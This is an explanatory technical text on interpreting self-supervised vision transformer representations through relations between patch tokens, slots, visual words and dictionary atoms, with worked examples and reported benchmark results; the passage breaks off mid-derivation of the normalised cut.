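# Interpreting self-supervised image representations through the relations between their learned entities

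## What these representations are and what it means to interpret them afterwards

A self-supervised image model is a neural network that learns from pictures without human labels. Its training task comes from the pictures themselves, such as matching two views of one photograph or filling in hidden parts. The network represents each picture as a set of vectors, which are long lists of numbers. People use these vectors to classify images, outline objects or estimate depth. Nobody has assigned a meaning to any of the vectors, because nobody supplied words like "dog", "edge" or "shadow" during training.

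Interpreting a representation after training means assigning its vectors meanings that people can understand. In the relational approach, an interpreter chooses which vectors to treat as units, measures the relations between pairs of them, and compares the resulting pattern with what the image shows.

### From image to patch tokens

Most of the models discussed here are vision transformers, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted from language processing in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The network cuts an image of H × W pixels into square patches of P × P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. For example, a 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives a 14 × 14 grid, or 196 patches. The network multiplies the list of pixel values in each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in the "Base" size). It then adds a position embedding,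 a learned vector for that place in the grid. The vector for a patch is called a patch token at every layer. One extra vector, the class token, belongs to no patch, and its final state serves as a summary of the whole image.

Tokens exchange information through self-attention. In each layer the network computes three shorter vectors from every token: a query q, a key k and a value v, all of length D_h. It takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key, divides by √D_h, and applies the softmax function, which turns the results into positive weights that add up to one:

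A = softmax(qkᵀ / √D_h), SA(z) = Av

Row i of table A therefore holds the weights token i uses to combine the values of all the tokens, including its own. Several such "heads" run in parallel. The layer adds their combined output to the old token, and a small network then processes each token separately.

Attention is the only step at which one token can affect another. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* that any grouping of patches into objects has to arise through relations between tokens, since a single token is the smallest unit the network has. Attention also soon gives each token information from outside its own patch. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads gather information from most of the image even in the lowest layers. A token from a dog's ear may therefore carry information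 about the grass behind it, and this leakage complicates any attempt to say what a token stands for.

### How the models learn

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which learns by self-distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher" with the same architecture. The teacher receives two large crops of a photograph, and the student receives those and several small ones. Each network turns its class token into a probability distribution over a set of outputs with no assigned meaning, and training lowers the cross-entropy −Σ P_t log P_s between teacher and student on different crops. This training updates only the student directly, and the teacher's weights are a slowly updated moving average of the student's. The two networks could match perfectly without learning anything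 about the images if they gave the same output for every picture. DINO prevents this by subtracting a running mean from the teacher's outputs, which keeps any single output from dominating, and by sharpening them, which keeps the distribution from becoming uniform. After training, the class token's attention traced the outlines of objects.

DINO's loss uses only the class token. *DINOv2* (2023) added a loss for patch tokens. Training hides some patches from the student but not from the teacher, and the student must match the teacher's output at those positions. The final model was trained on 142 million curated images. In a shorter training run, leaving out the patch loss lowered a segmentation score (the overlap between predicted and true regions) from 47.1 to 44.2, while accuracy on the ImageNet classification benchmark fell only from 85.8% to 85.3%. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues,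 2025) kept both losses and scaled the model up to 6.7 billion parameters and the training set to 1.689 billion images. Smaller networks distilled from this model are still widely used. For example, *UltraBench 2* (2026) uses four of them as general-purpose baselines for ultrasound images.

Masked reconstruction trains a network to predict missing pixels. The masked autoencoder (MAE) in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) removes a random 75% of an image's patches and passes the rest through the main network. A small decoder, discarded after training, then predicts the missing pixel values, and the loss is the mean squared error on the removed patches. The high proportion matters because images are redundant. If only a few patches were missing, the network could fill each one from its neighbours without learning much about objects. The loss has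 no term that rewards similar vectors for two views of the same dog, which matters when MAE and DINO give different results on the same test.

CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), is a comparison case because it learned from 400 million images paired with text. One network encodes the images and another encodes the text. For each batch of N pairs, training computes the similarity between every image and every text, then raises the N values for true pairs and lowers the other N² − N. With batches of 32,768 pairs, each step includes more than a billion false pairings. Because the image and text vectors share a space, a person can encode a word and see which images fall near it, which DINO and MAE do not allow.

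### Why a vector has no name, and why comparisons help

Text is already divided into words, but He and colleagues note that images are recorded light "without a semantic decomposition into the visual analogue of words". A patch is a square from a grid, so its border may cut an ear in half.

The coordinates of a patch token are no easier to interpret. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of DINOv2, lists the problems researchers met when they tried to read single neurons as concepts. One neuron responds to several unrelated things, the neurons depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, and a network can encode far more features than it has neurons.

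The choice of axes is arbitrary in the sense that rotating all the vectors together changes their coordinates but not their dot products. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a dot product of 0.8. A quarter turn takes them to (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), whose dot product is still 0.8. The same holds for any number of tokens. If the rows of a matrix X are token vectors and Q is a rotation, then (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The matrix XXᵀ, known as the Gram matrix, contains the dot product of every pair of tokens. For vectors scaled to length one, these dot products are cosine similarities, which equal 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at a right angle.

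DINOv3 puts this to practical use. During its long training, Siméoni and colleagues saw classification improve steadily while segmentation declined after about 200,000 iterations. At that stage, a map of similarities to one chosen patch was smooth and well localised. By 600,000 iterations, more and more irrelevant patches had become similar to it. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, adds the loss

L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²_F

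where X_S holds the student's normalised patch tokens, X_G holds those of an earlier checkpoint, and the double bars with the subscript F tell the reader to square every entry of the difference and add up. The loss leaves the vectors "free to move" as long as their mutual similarities stay put. Segmentation improved clearly within 10,000 iterations. The other losses kept running as well, so the repair was not the work of similarities alone, but it is good evidence that much of what makes patch tokens useful lies in how they compare. *GramLoop* (2026) exploits the same table in a frozen DINOv3, using it to decide which recomputed features to accept without any further training.

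A second advantage of comparisons is that an interpreter can check them against facts about the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues did this with their position embeddings, which contain no information about the two-dimensional layout at the start of training. After training, which in this case used labels, they compared each embedding with all the others. Neighbouring positions had similar embeddings, and so did positions in the same row or column. The table of similarities showed a grid that nobody could have read from the coordinates of a single embedding, and it could be checked against the true positions.

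However, similarities within one image do not fully describe a representation. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a model can match these similarities without representing the same spot consistently across two views or retaining recoverable pixel detail. In its experiments with anchoring to a DINO checkpoint, a Base-sized model improved markedly at correspondence, while results for decoding appearance were mixed. In a Large model, appearance became easier to decode from the deep layers, but correspondence did not improve consistently.

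### Two dogs on a lawn

An entity is a vector that the interpreter treats as standing for one thing. It can be a patch token, a slot (one of a few vectors that compete for regions of the image), a visual word (the centre of a cluster of similar vectors) or a dictionary atom (a direction that a sparse autoencoder finds). A relation is a property of a pair of entities, such as how similar they are, whether they belong to the same object, or whether one lies to the left of the other. The interpreter keeps the model's weights frozen, because further training could introduce the structure the interpreter is looking for.

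A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on frozen vectors. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in language research, Belinkov (2021) writes it as g: f_l(x) → z, where f_l(x) is the model's vector for input x at layer l and z is the property to predict. The values of z usually come from human annotation, but researchers use these labels to train only the probe, not the model.

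The interpretation is therefore post hoc, with meanings assigned after training. The alternative is to build structure into the model, as slot-based models do by making image regions compete for a fixed set of vectors. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) makes a related distinction between transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from it, but notes that the division is not absolute. Built-in structure shows the interpreter where to look for objects but constrains the model's design. Post-hoc interpretation can start from the strongest existing models, but each meaning it assigns needs supporting evidence.

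Suppose a photograph of two dogs on a lawn is cut into 196 patches. The interpreter first chooses the entities, in this case the patch tokens, and then measures a relation, cosine similarity, for all 19,110 pairs. To see the result, the interpreter selects a token on the left dog's ear and colours each of the other patches by its similarity to that token. The left dog might come out bright, the right dog slightly less bright, and the lawn dark.

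The interpreter now proposes that high similarity marks patches of the same object. So far, the map is consistent with "same dog", but also with "same kind of animal" and "brown fur". To test "same dog", the interpreter can outline the two dogs by hand and count how often similarity separates one from the other. If it hardly ever does, "same dog" is wrong, but "same kind of animal" is still possible. An image of a white dog beside a brown cushion would test "brown fur".

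The pattern might have appeared anyway. If each dog covers 30 patches, there are 1,770 pairs of dog patches, 870 within the same dog and 900 across the two, so someone who always answers "different dogs" is right 51% of the time. A better rule assigns two patches to the same dog whenever they are close together in the grid. If the dogs stand well apart, that rule does very well without using a model. The interpreter therefore needs pictures in which the dogs overlap. Always answering "different" can score higher on real datasets, and was right for 72.6% of pairs in the one that Li and colleagues used.

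### Decodable, used, correctly named

Suppose a probe passes these checks and tells the two dogs apart. Saying that the model represents individual dogs could then mean making any of three claims, which differ greatly in strength.

The weakest claim about a representation is that information can be decoded from it. Belinkov describes training a probe as estimating the mutual information between the vectors and a property, and stresses that the score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model. For the same reason, a poor score from a linear probe does not show that the information is absent. On ImageNet, a linear probe on MAE reached 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning one transformer block raised this to 81.0%, and fine-tuning the whole model raised it to 84.9%. Some of the gain may come from new learning during fine-tuning, but He and colleagues take it as a sign of strong features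 that a linear probe misses.

A good score is also limited as evidence that a state is a representation. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) holds that even high mutual information is not enough, and that later processing must also be sensitive to the state's content. Its example is tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age without any system reading them. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the same worry about probes, since correlations are easy to find.

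To claim that the model uses the information, researchers need to change part of the representation and check whether later behaviour changes as predicted. Such tests have given mixed results. In Belinkov's account, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's vectors and improved its handling of subject-verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties that probes could read very well, and found that the model's performance did not necessarily drop much. For images, Li and colleagues took the component found by their same-object probe and shuffled it among the patches of a picture, which worsened both segmentation and DINO's own training loss. They still say they have not established a causal link between object grouping and performance on later tasks. Their caution is sound because the experiment depends on the probe separating grouping cleanly from everything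 else in the vector.

A criterion based on use also has to specify what the representation is used for. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed criteria for representation that include use in performing a particular task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying claims about representation to a task makes them less general and so less explanatory. For self-supervised image models, the narrower, task-specific claim looks safer. These models have no task beyond their training objective, and Fel and colleagues found that classification, segmentation and depth estimation on the same frozen DINOv2 used different sets of dictionary atoms that often barely overlapped.

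The strongest claim is that the human name is the right one. Another of Harding's criteria is that the vector must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* rejects this as a condition on representation, but it is still a useful test of a name. If "same dog" is correct, then when a picture's vectors merge two overlapping dogs, a segmentation system built on those vectors should draw one outline around both. If the mistakes follow fur colour instead, colour is the better name.

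Probes give little help in finding such a name because, as Belinkov notes, someone has to define the property before a probe can test for it. Names that come from looking at pictures can also be wrong. Among the atoms that matter most for classification, Fel and colleagues found some that are active everywhere in an image except on the object. In the photograph of the dogs, such an atom would be active on the lawn, and a person would probably call it "grass". The atom can be read from the vectors and the classifier relies on it, but the name leaves out that the atom is active on a patch because the patch contains no dog.

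## Choosing the entities: patches, slots, clusters and dictionary atoms

Before measuring any relation in the photograph of the two dogs, an interpreter has to choose the entities to relate. The same frozen model can supply 196 patch tokens, a handful of regions, or a list of parts and textures that recur across thousands of other photographs. This choice limits what the interpreter can conclude. For instance, an interpreter can learn little about how the model relates one dog to the other from the similarity between two patches without knowing which patches make up each dog.

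### Patch tokens

Patch tokens take the least work to obtain because the interpreter reads them directly from a chosen layer of the frozen model. This requires no further training, so no second network can add its own structure.

A token may not represent just one thing, and training that matches whole images makes more information from the rest of the image leak into it. One random crop of a street may show a bicycle and another a shop window, yet training still pushes the summaries of the two crops to agree. Geusen and Konukoglu (2026) argue in *Mask-Supervised Object-Centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* that this rewards each patch for encoding the scene instead of the object at its location. They cite earlier work in which networks used some patches to store information about the whole image.

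They also tested how well plain clustering of final-layer tokens recovers objects. On ADE20k, a collection of annotated scenes, they removed the background patches and gave the clustering algorithm k-means the true number of objects, which an interpreter would not know for a new image. Even with this help, DINOv2 scored only 0.273 and DINOv3 0.354 on the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect one. However, k-means weights all directions in the token vectors equally, so it could miss object identity that is encoded in only a few directions.

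### Slots

Slots are meant to stand for whole objects. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard method in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. The method condenses N input vectors into K slots, and for photographs K is usually about 7. The slots start as random draws from a normal distribution with a learned mean and spread. The method then updates them over several rounds, three in the original experiments.

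In each round, learned matrices turn every slot into a query and every input vector into a key and a value. The dot products of keys and queries, divided by √D (D is their length), fill a table M with a row for each patch and a column for each slot. The softmax runs along the rows:

attn_ij = exp(M_ij) / Σ_l exp(M_il)

Here i is a patch, j is a slot and l runs over all the slots. In slot attention, each patch divides a total weight of one among the slots, whereas in ordinary self-attention each token divides it among the tokens it reads from. If a patch on the left dog's ear has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three slots, the slots receive 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 of the patch's weight. Slots compete in the sense that one can gain a larger share of a patch only if the others lose some.

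Each slot then averages the values v_i of the patches, weighted by its shares:

W_ij = attn_ij / Σ_l attn_lj, update_j = Σ_i W_ij v_i

In this formula l runs over the patches. Dividing by the sum keeps the updates on the same scale whether a slot covers ten patches or a hundred. A small recurrent network, shared by all slots, combines each slot's update with its previous state. The revised slots then produce the queries for the next round. Locatello and colleagues observed that slots still mixed parts of several objects after the first round but specialised in single objects by the second.

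Slot attention resembles soft k-means, with slots as the cluster centres, and *When Slots Compete* (2026) describes it that way. Unlike k-means, it learns how to measure similarity and how to update the centres. All slots share the same weights and differ only in their random starting points, so slot 3 in one photograph has no special connection to slot 3 in another. An interpreter who wants to compare dogs across photographs must match slots by their content.

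Training, rather than anything in these equations, pushes the slots to represent objects. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask, blends the pictures according to the masks, and is penalised for every difference from the original pixels. With few slots available, one slot per object is an efficient way to describe a scene of simple shapes. On CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes of geometric solids, slot attention scored 98.8% on the adjusted Rand index in scenes with up to six objects, while a version with an ordinary network in place of slot attention scored 60.4%. Removing colour from the pictures barely changed the result. Surplus slots stayed empty apart from the background, which the model tended to spread over all of them. Training sometimes failed even on simple scenes, and on a dataset of coloured blocks, one of five runs cut the images into stripes.

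Locatello and colleagues expected slot attention to have trouble with complicated backgrounds and textures, and it did on photographs. In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2023) found that on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, slot attention produced patterns unrelated to the content. On realistic synthetic scenes, it did about as well as cutting the picture into regular blocks. They attribute this to the pixel loss, which a network can lower quickly by matching low-level features such as colour statistics. Colour is enough to pick out a red cube on a grey floor, but a dog may have several colours and share one of them with the lawn.

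Their model, DINOSAUR, keeps slot attention and changes what the slots must reconstruct. If h holds the patch tokens of a frozen DINO and z the slots, training minimises

L_rec = ‖y − h‖², y = Decoder(z)

DINO's tokens vary less within an object than pixels do, so grouping patches by object now helps reconstruction. The experiments support this account well. Slot attention on frozen DINO features still produced stripes when the target was pixels. When the target was DINO features, an encoder trained from random weights worked about as well as a pretrained one. The choice of self-supervised model mattered less, with DINO targets giving an adjusted Rand index of 40.9% on COCO and MAE targets giving 37.7%.

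The choice of decoder strongly affected what the slots captured. One version decodes each slot separately with a small network and blends the results by mask. The other uses a transformer that predicts the tokens one at a time from all the slots and the preceding tokens. On COCO, the transformer version matched the masks of whole classes better, with an overlap of 39.7% against 30.9%. The simpler decoder scored higher on the adjusted Rand index for individual objects, at 40.5% against 34.1%. Seitzer and colleagues found that the transformer tends to put related objects in one slot. Both versions used the same DINO tokens, so two dogs in one slot may reflect the decoder rather than DINO. *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) notes that powerful decoders of this kind may also neglect the slots and rely on the preceding true tokens.

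Combining features from several models makes it even harder to attribute a slot to one of them. *FORLA* (Liao, Jogan and colleagues, 2025) stacked the features of DINO, MAE, CLIP and the segmentation model SAM. On COCO, stacking alone gave slightly worse mask overlap than DINO features (22.5% against 24.0%). With a trained adapter and training shared across datasets, overlap reached 27.2%. These slots describe a learned mixture of the four models' features, so they are weak evidence about any one model.

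### Where slot methods stand

Models trained specifically for segmentation have since overtaken slot methods at finding objects, the task slot methods were meant for. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* They scored each method by taking the predicted mask that best overlaps each true object and averaging the overlaps. On synthetic scenes with 11 to 23 objects, the segmentation model HQES scored 63.8%, and FT-DINOSAUR, a slot method that also fine-tunes the encoder, scored 29.9%. They conclude that separating objects is now largely solved. The two kinds of mask are still not interchangeable for interpretation, because HQES works from the pixels and would draw the same outlines whatever representation was being studied, while DINOSAUR's slots at least depend on DINO's tokens.

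Seven slots can keep much of the image information needed to answer the questions in VQAv2, a visual question-answering benchmark. In *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) connected different image encoders to a language model. The larger of their two systems scored 74.9% on VQAv2 with all 196 DINOv2 tokens, 66.2% with seven slots from a DINOSAUR trained on DINOv2, 69.9% with the best slot model, and 45.8% with random noise in place of the image. The gap between DINOv2 and DINOSAUR was wider on a benchmark with misleading captions, such as ones that swap the attributes of two objects, where DINOv2 scored 88.1% and DINOSAUR 78.2%.

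Good masks did not guarantee useful slots in these tests. FT-DINOSAUR found objects on COCO more accurately than the frozen version but answered fewer questions correctly, possibly because fine-tuning on a small dataset had damaged its features. The slot whose mask covers the left dog also may not be the slot on which answers about that dog depend. Singh and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer in proportion to how well the slot masks covered the relevant objects, and their best model scored 41.3%. When they counted only the masks of the slots that most affected the answer, the score fell to 15.9%. The exact figure depends on how one measures a slot's effect, but the drop is large.

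Several slots can divide an object between them. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (2026) points out that slot attention is trained without an explicit term favouring one slot per object, so an object can be split if that improves the reconstruction. For video, the paper proposes starting training with very few slots, so that each must cover a broad region, and adding more where the reconstruction is poor.

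### Objects from supplied masks

An interpreter who already has object outlines can average the patch tokens inside each one instead of using slots, which works well for recognising particular objects. Geusen and Konukoglu averaged tokens within true masks in NAVI, a dataset that shows the same objects in different poses and places. With five example vectors per object, matching each new photograph to its nearest example gave 97.2% balanced accuracy for DINOv2 and 98.6% for DINOv3, so the tokens evidently contain enough information to identify an outlined object. The same models did poorly when k-means had to group patches by object.

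Geusen and Konukoglu's own model uses outlines during training. It extends LeJEPA, a self-supervised method for whole images, to the objects within them. The network pools the patches inside each mask into an object vector z, and training minimises

(1/d) ‖μ_k − z_v,k‖²

where z_v,k is the d-number vector for object k in view v, and μ_k is that object's average over all views. A second term spreads the vectors out so that they cannot all become identical. A third makes patches of one object similar to each other and different from every other patch in the picture. Finally, training cuts objects out and pastes them into other photographs, so that some pairs of views have only the object in common.

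The effect of pasting is direct evidence about leakage. Aligning object vectors without pasting or the patch-level term gave 51.2% on NAVI, below the whole-image method's 55.6%. Geusen and Konukoglu attribute this shortfall to scene context that the object vectors still absorbed. The patch-level term raised the score to 56.2% and pasting raised it to 78.3%, although each figure comes from a single training run. The finished model also beat DINOv3 in the k-means test on ADE20k, scoring 0.423 against 0.354, after training on far fewer images. But finding objects in this model is weak evidence about self-supervised learning, because the training masks supplied the objects.

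### Visual words

Slots and masks divide up one picture. To ask whether the dog in this photograph is the same kind of thing as a dog in another, the interpreter needs entities that many pictures share. The simplest are visual words, which come from running k-means on region vectors pooled from the whole dataset. Each region vector r_i might be a slot or the average of the tokens inside a mask. For a chosen number of words V, k-means looks for centres μ_1 to μ_V that minimise

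Σ_i ‖r_i − μ_c(i)‖²

where c(i) is the word assigned to region i. The algorithm assigns every region to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its regions, and repeats until the assignments settle. The distances come from dot products, since ‖a − b‖² = a·a + b·b − 2a·b. A rotation of all the vectors therefore leaves the groups unchanged, and the arbitrary choice of axes does no harm.

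Seitzer and colleagues used this construction to assign slots to classes. After training DINOSAUR, they clustered the features associated with its slots across a dataset, then matched the clusters to annotated classes to maximise the overlap. On the PASCAL VOC photographs the overlap was 37.2%, compared with 50.0% for the best method of the time, which trained an additional segmentation network. Because the matching uses the correct labels, the score measures how well the clusters can be named when those labels are already known.

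Each region gets exactly one word, which makes counting easy but means that a brown dog cannot belong to both a "dog" cluster and a "brown" one. Leakage can also determine the grouping. If the vectors for dogs carry enough information about their surroundings, k-means may separate dogs on grass from dogs on sofas, and a person who sees only cut-out dogs would struggle to understand why.

### Dictionary atoms

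A dictionary lets a vector be several things at once. It approximates each token as a weighted sum of a few directions, the atoms, from a long shared list. In matrix form the task is

min ‖A − ZD‖²_F, with at most k non-zero numbers in each row of Z

A has one row for each of n tokens and one column for each of their d coordinates. Each of the m rows of D is an atom of length d. Z is an n × m table of codes, which give the amount of each atom in each token. The double bars with the subscript F again mean the sum of the squared entries. A token from the dog's ear might be coded as 0.9 times one atom plus 0.4 times another, with zeros for the rest. The interpreter would then try to work out what those two atoms mean.

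The dictionary can contain more atoms than the tokens have dimensions (m > d). Without the limit k, such a dictionary could reconstruct the tokens perfectly in countless ways. The limit reflects the idea that a large collection of images contains very many concepts but any one image contains few. As with k-means, the objective does not depend on the choice of axes, so rotating the tokens and atoms together leaves the codes and the error unchanged.

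A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns the atoms together with a fast way to compute the codes. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, give the common form as

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is one token and x̂ is its reconstruction. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b_pre, multiplies by the matrix W_enc and adds another offset, b_enc, to get m scores. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative values to zero. The columns of W_dec are the atoms, and b_dec is an offset added to every reconstruction. Training minimises ‖x̂ − x‖². An older version uses no TopK and instead adds a penalty λ‖z‖₁, a constant times the sum of the codes' absolute values, which pushes most codes towards zero.

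Dictionary settings vary widely. *DB-KSVD* (2025) learned 4,096 atoms from DINOv2's vectors of 384 or 768 numbers and allowed 16, 32 or 64 non-zero codes, while the DINOv2 study by Fel and colleagues built a dictionary of 32,000 atoms. *DB-KSVD* used only class tokens, so its atoms describe whole images. On DINOv2's rabbit class, *Archetypal SAE* (2025) found separate atoms for ears, body, face and paws. The method's main attraction is that it finds parts like these without anyone specifying them, though atoms can differ from one training run to the next.

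Dictionaries are less useful when the interpreter already knows what to look for. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation on 113 text classification tasks in which classifiers trained on a language model's sparse codes did no better than ones trained on its original vectors. They explain that a reconstruction cannot contain more information than the vector it came from, and recommend using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts and other methods to act on known ones. The evidence comes from language models, but the reasoning also applies to images, so a probe on the patch tokens is a better way to test for "same dog" than a dictionary.

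Atoms can also be too narrow. The usual objective limits the number of active atoms but has no term that accounts for which atoms belong together, so a dog may be split into separate atoms for fur, outline and muzzle. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) traces this splitting to the assumption that atoms occur independently.

### Part concepts without labels

Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, criticise sparse codes for mixing what a thing is with how it looks. Their method, which works on a frozen model and needs no labels or text, stores the two separately. It learns 1,024 prototypes w_n and compares each with the vector z_u at every position u of an enlarged feature map:

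score_n,u = −‖z_u − w_n‖²

A softmax over the prototypes turns the scores into shares, and the 16 prototypes with the largest average share become the concepts for that image. The method assigns each position to the best-matching one of the 16, so the concepts never overlap. For each concept, it averages the vectors in the concept's region, scales this average and the prototype to length one, subtracts the prototype, and rounds the difference to an entry in a small learned code table. The result is the concept's attribute. For example, a prototype could mark wheels in general, and the attribute could record the kind of wheel.

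A decoder must predict the frozen model's summary of the image using only the concepts, their positions and their attributes. With DINOv2, a linear probe on the decoder's output reached 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% on the original summary. Accuracy fell by 12.2 points without the attributes, so the concepts and their positions alone leave out much of the information DINOv2 uses to distinguish classes.

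The prototypes also matched object parts fairly well. Pardyl and colleagues took annotated parts from the PartImageNet dataset and searched all other images for the same part by comparing concepts. DisParQ had a mean average precision of 30.5%, compared with 18.1% for the best sparse autoencoder. In a study with 120 people, participants picked the region that matched a DisParQ concept 69% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But DisParQ combines features from several layers and uses the original image to sharpen the map. Some of its neat boundaries may come from these additions, so if an argument depends on a boundary, that boundary should also be visible in the raw tokens.

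### Matching the entity to the question

Patch tokens are usually the right choice for questions about one image, such as which places the model represents similarly, because they need no extra training. Questions about object instances, such as whether the left dog resembles the right one, require one vector per dog. Averaging tokens inside hand-drawn or automatic masks is now the more dependable way to get those vectors. But supplied masks can't show whether the representation itself separates the dogs, because the masks already separate them. Slots with the simpler decoder are a better guide to that, and comparing them with k-means on the same tokens shows what slot training has added.

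For questions about parts, DisParQ's prototypes are suitable when each image location should have one label, and dictionary atoms are suitable when several properties may overlap. For concepts shared across a dataset, visual words give a compact inventory that is easy to count, while atoms give a longer, more detailed one with many more meanings to check.

The interpreter usually has to choose how many slots, visual words, DisParQ prototypes or dictionary atoms to use, and that number affects what they find. With two slots, the photograph might divide into dogs and lawn. With three, each dog could get its own slot, and with ten, the heads and legs might separate. Seitzer and colleagues found that the number of slots affected whether objects stayed whole, and that a fixed number was often wrong for the image. Some newer methods choose the number for each image. Ouyang et al. (2026) report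 in *QASA* that these methods often favour prominent objects over fine structures and still perform worse than methods with a fixed number, although their own method does better on complex scenes.

Reconstruction error cannot determine how many clusters to use, because the best achievable k-means error never rises when a centre is added. For dictionaries, adding atoms can improve one measure of how well they match parts and worsen another. Pardyl and colleagues compared versions of one sparse autoencoder with 1,024 and 49,152 atoms. The top match was a correct part more often in the larger version (48.6% against 41.9%), but mean average precision over all matches fell from 11.8% to 8.0%, as one would expect if the extra atoms had split single parts into several. Another autoencoder improved slightly on both measures when it went from 1,024 to 2,048 atoms, so there is no general rule about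 size. Anyone who claims that a model has a concept of "dog's ear" should rerun the analysis with perhaps half and twice as many entities, and report whether one for the ear still appears.

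## Measuring relations between entities within one image

An interpreter can measure the cosine similarity, attention weight, and slot mask overlap between entities from a single image without labels, whereas co-occurrence requires counts over many images. None of the first three directly measures whether two patches belong to the same object.

### Cosine similarity and the choice of threshold

Cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors scaled to length one, ranges from −1 to 1. It is symmetric, so the order in which the ear and the paw are compared doesn't matter. The Gram matrix of the scaled vectors, which holds these values for all pairs, is also called an affinity matrix. An affinity map shows one row of this matrix as colours on the patch grid.

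As with the two dogs, a high similarity may reflect a shared colour, class or position in the frame instead of a shared object. Also, two patches can both be similar to a third without being similar to each other, whereas two patches on the same object as a third must be on the same object as each other.

Four patches with vectors of length one are enough to show the consequences. Let a = (1, 0), b = (0.8, 0.6), c = (0, 1) and d = (−0.6, 0.8). Their similarities are:

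| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |
| **b** | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **c** | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| **d** | −0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

Suppose the interpreter links two patches whenever their similarity is at least 0.7, and counts each connected set as one entity. The only links are a–b and c–d, so there are two entities, {a, b} and {c, d}. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 also links b–c, which joins all four patches into one entity, even though the similarity between a and d is −0.6.

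The vectors are the same in both cases, so the number of entities depends on the interpreter's threshold. An interpreter who reports a number of objects should therefore also report the range of thresholds that gives it. Here, thresholds above 0.6 and up to 0.8 give two groups, higher ones give four single patches, and lower ones give a single group.

### Attention weights

The attention weight from token i to token j, which sets how much of j's value vector goes into i's output, usually differs from the weight from j to i. Suppose the four vectors above served as both queries and keys, with no division by √D_h. The dot product of a and b would be 0.8 in both directions, but the softmax would give a weight of 0.34 from a to b and 0.29 from b to a, because more patches are similar to b and its weights must still sum to one. In a trained model, queries and keys come from different matrices,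 so the dot products differ too.

A large attention weight between two patches does not necessarily mean they belong to the same object, since a patch on the dog may take in information from the lawn. Li and colleagues treat attention scores as changing edge weights in a graph of tokens, but require their same-object relation to be symmetric. Averaging the weights in the two directions would make attention symmetric too, but would discard the directional information that similarity lacks.

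The class token's attention is often used to show objects because it gives one map per head. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, attribute the stray bright areas in these maps to the training objective, which makes the class token summarise the whole image. They compare patches with each other instead of using the class token, measuring query, key and value similarity separately. All three measures picked out objects but made different errors. In one photograph, key similarity missed part of a man, while query and value similarity sometimes grouped background with the foreground. Useful heads were also spread over several layers, and four of the twelve heads in the final layer seldom belonged to the group that picked out objects.

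### The normalised cut

A threshold considers one pair at a time. The normalised cut instead looks for the best way to divide all the patches into two groups, A and B. Let E_ij be the weight of the link between patches i and j, and let C(A, B) be the sum of the weights of all links between the groups. C(A, V) is the sum of the links from patches in A to all patches, so it counts each link inside A twice, once from each end. The cost of a split is

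Ncut(A, B) = C(A, B) / C(A, V) + C(A, B) / C(B, V)

For the four patches, setting negative similarities to zero and leaving out links from a patch to itself leaves three links: a–b (0.8), b–c (0.6) and c–d (0.8). The split {a, b} | {c, d} cuts only b–c. Patch a's links sum to 0.8 and patch b's to 1.4, so C(A, V) is 2.2, and C(B, V) is the same by symmetry. The value of this split is therefore 0.6/2.2 + 0.6/2.2, or about 0.55. The value of {a} | {b, c, d} is 0.8/0.8 + 0.8/3.6, or about 1.22, and the other five possible splits have values at least that high.

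The denominators stop the method from just cutting off a weakly linked patch. If the c–d link were only 0.5, isolating d would cut less total link weight than separating the two pairs (0.5 against 0.6). But the normalised cut would still be lower for the two pairs, at 0.65 against 1.15 for isolating d.

An image with 196 patches has 2¹⁹⁵ − 1 possible splits, far too many to check. The standard shortcut gives every patch a real number y_i in place of a group label and solves

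(D − E) y = λ D y

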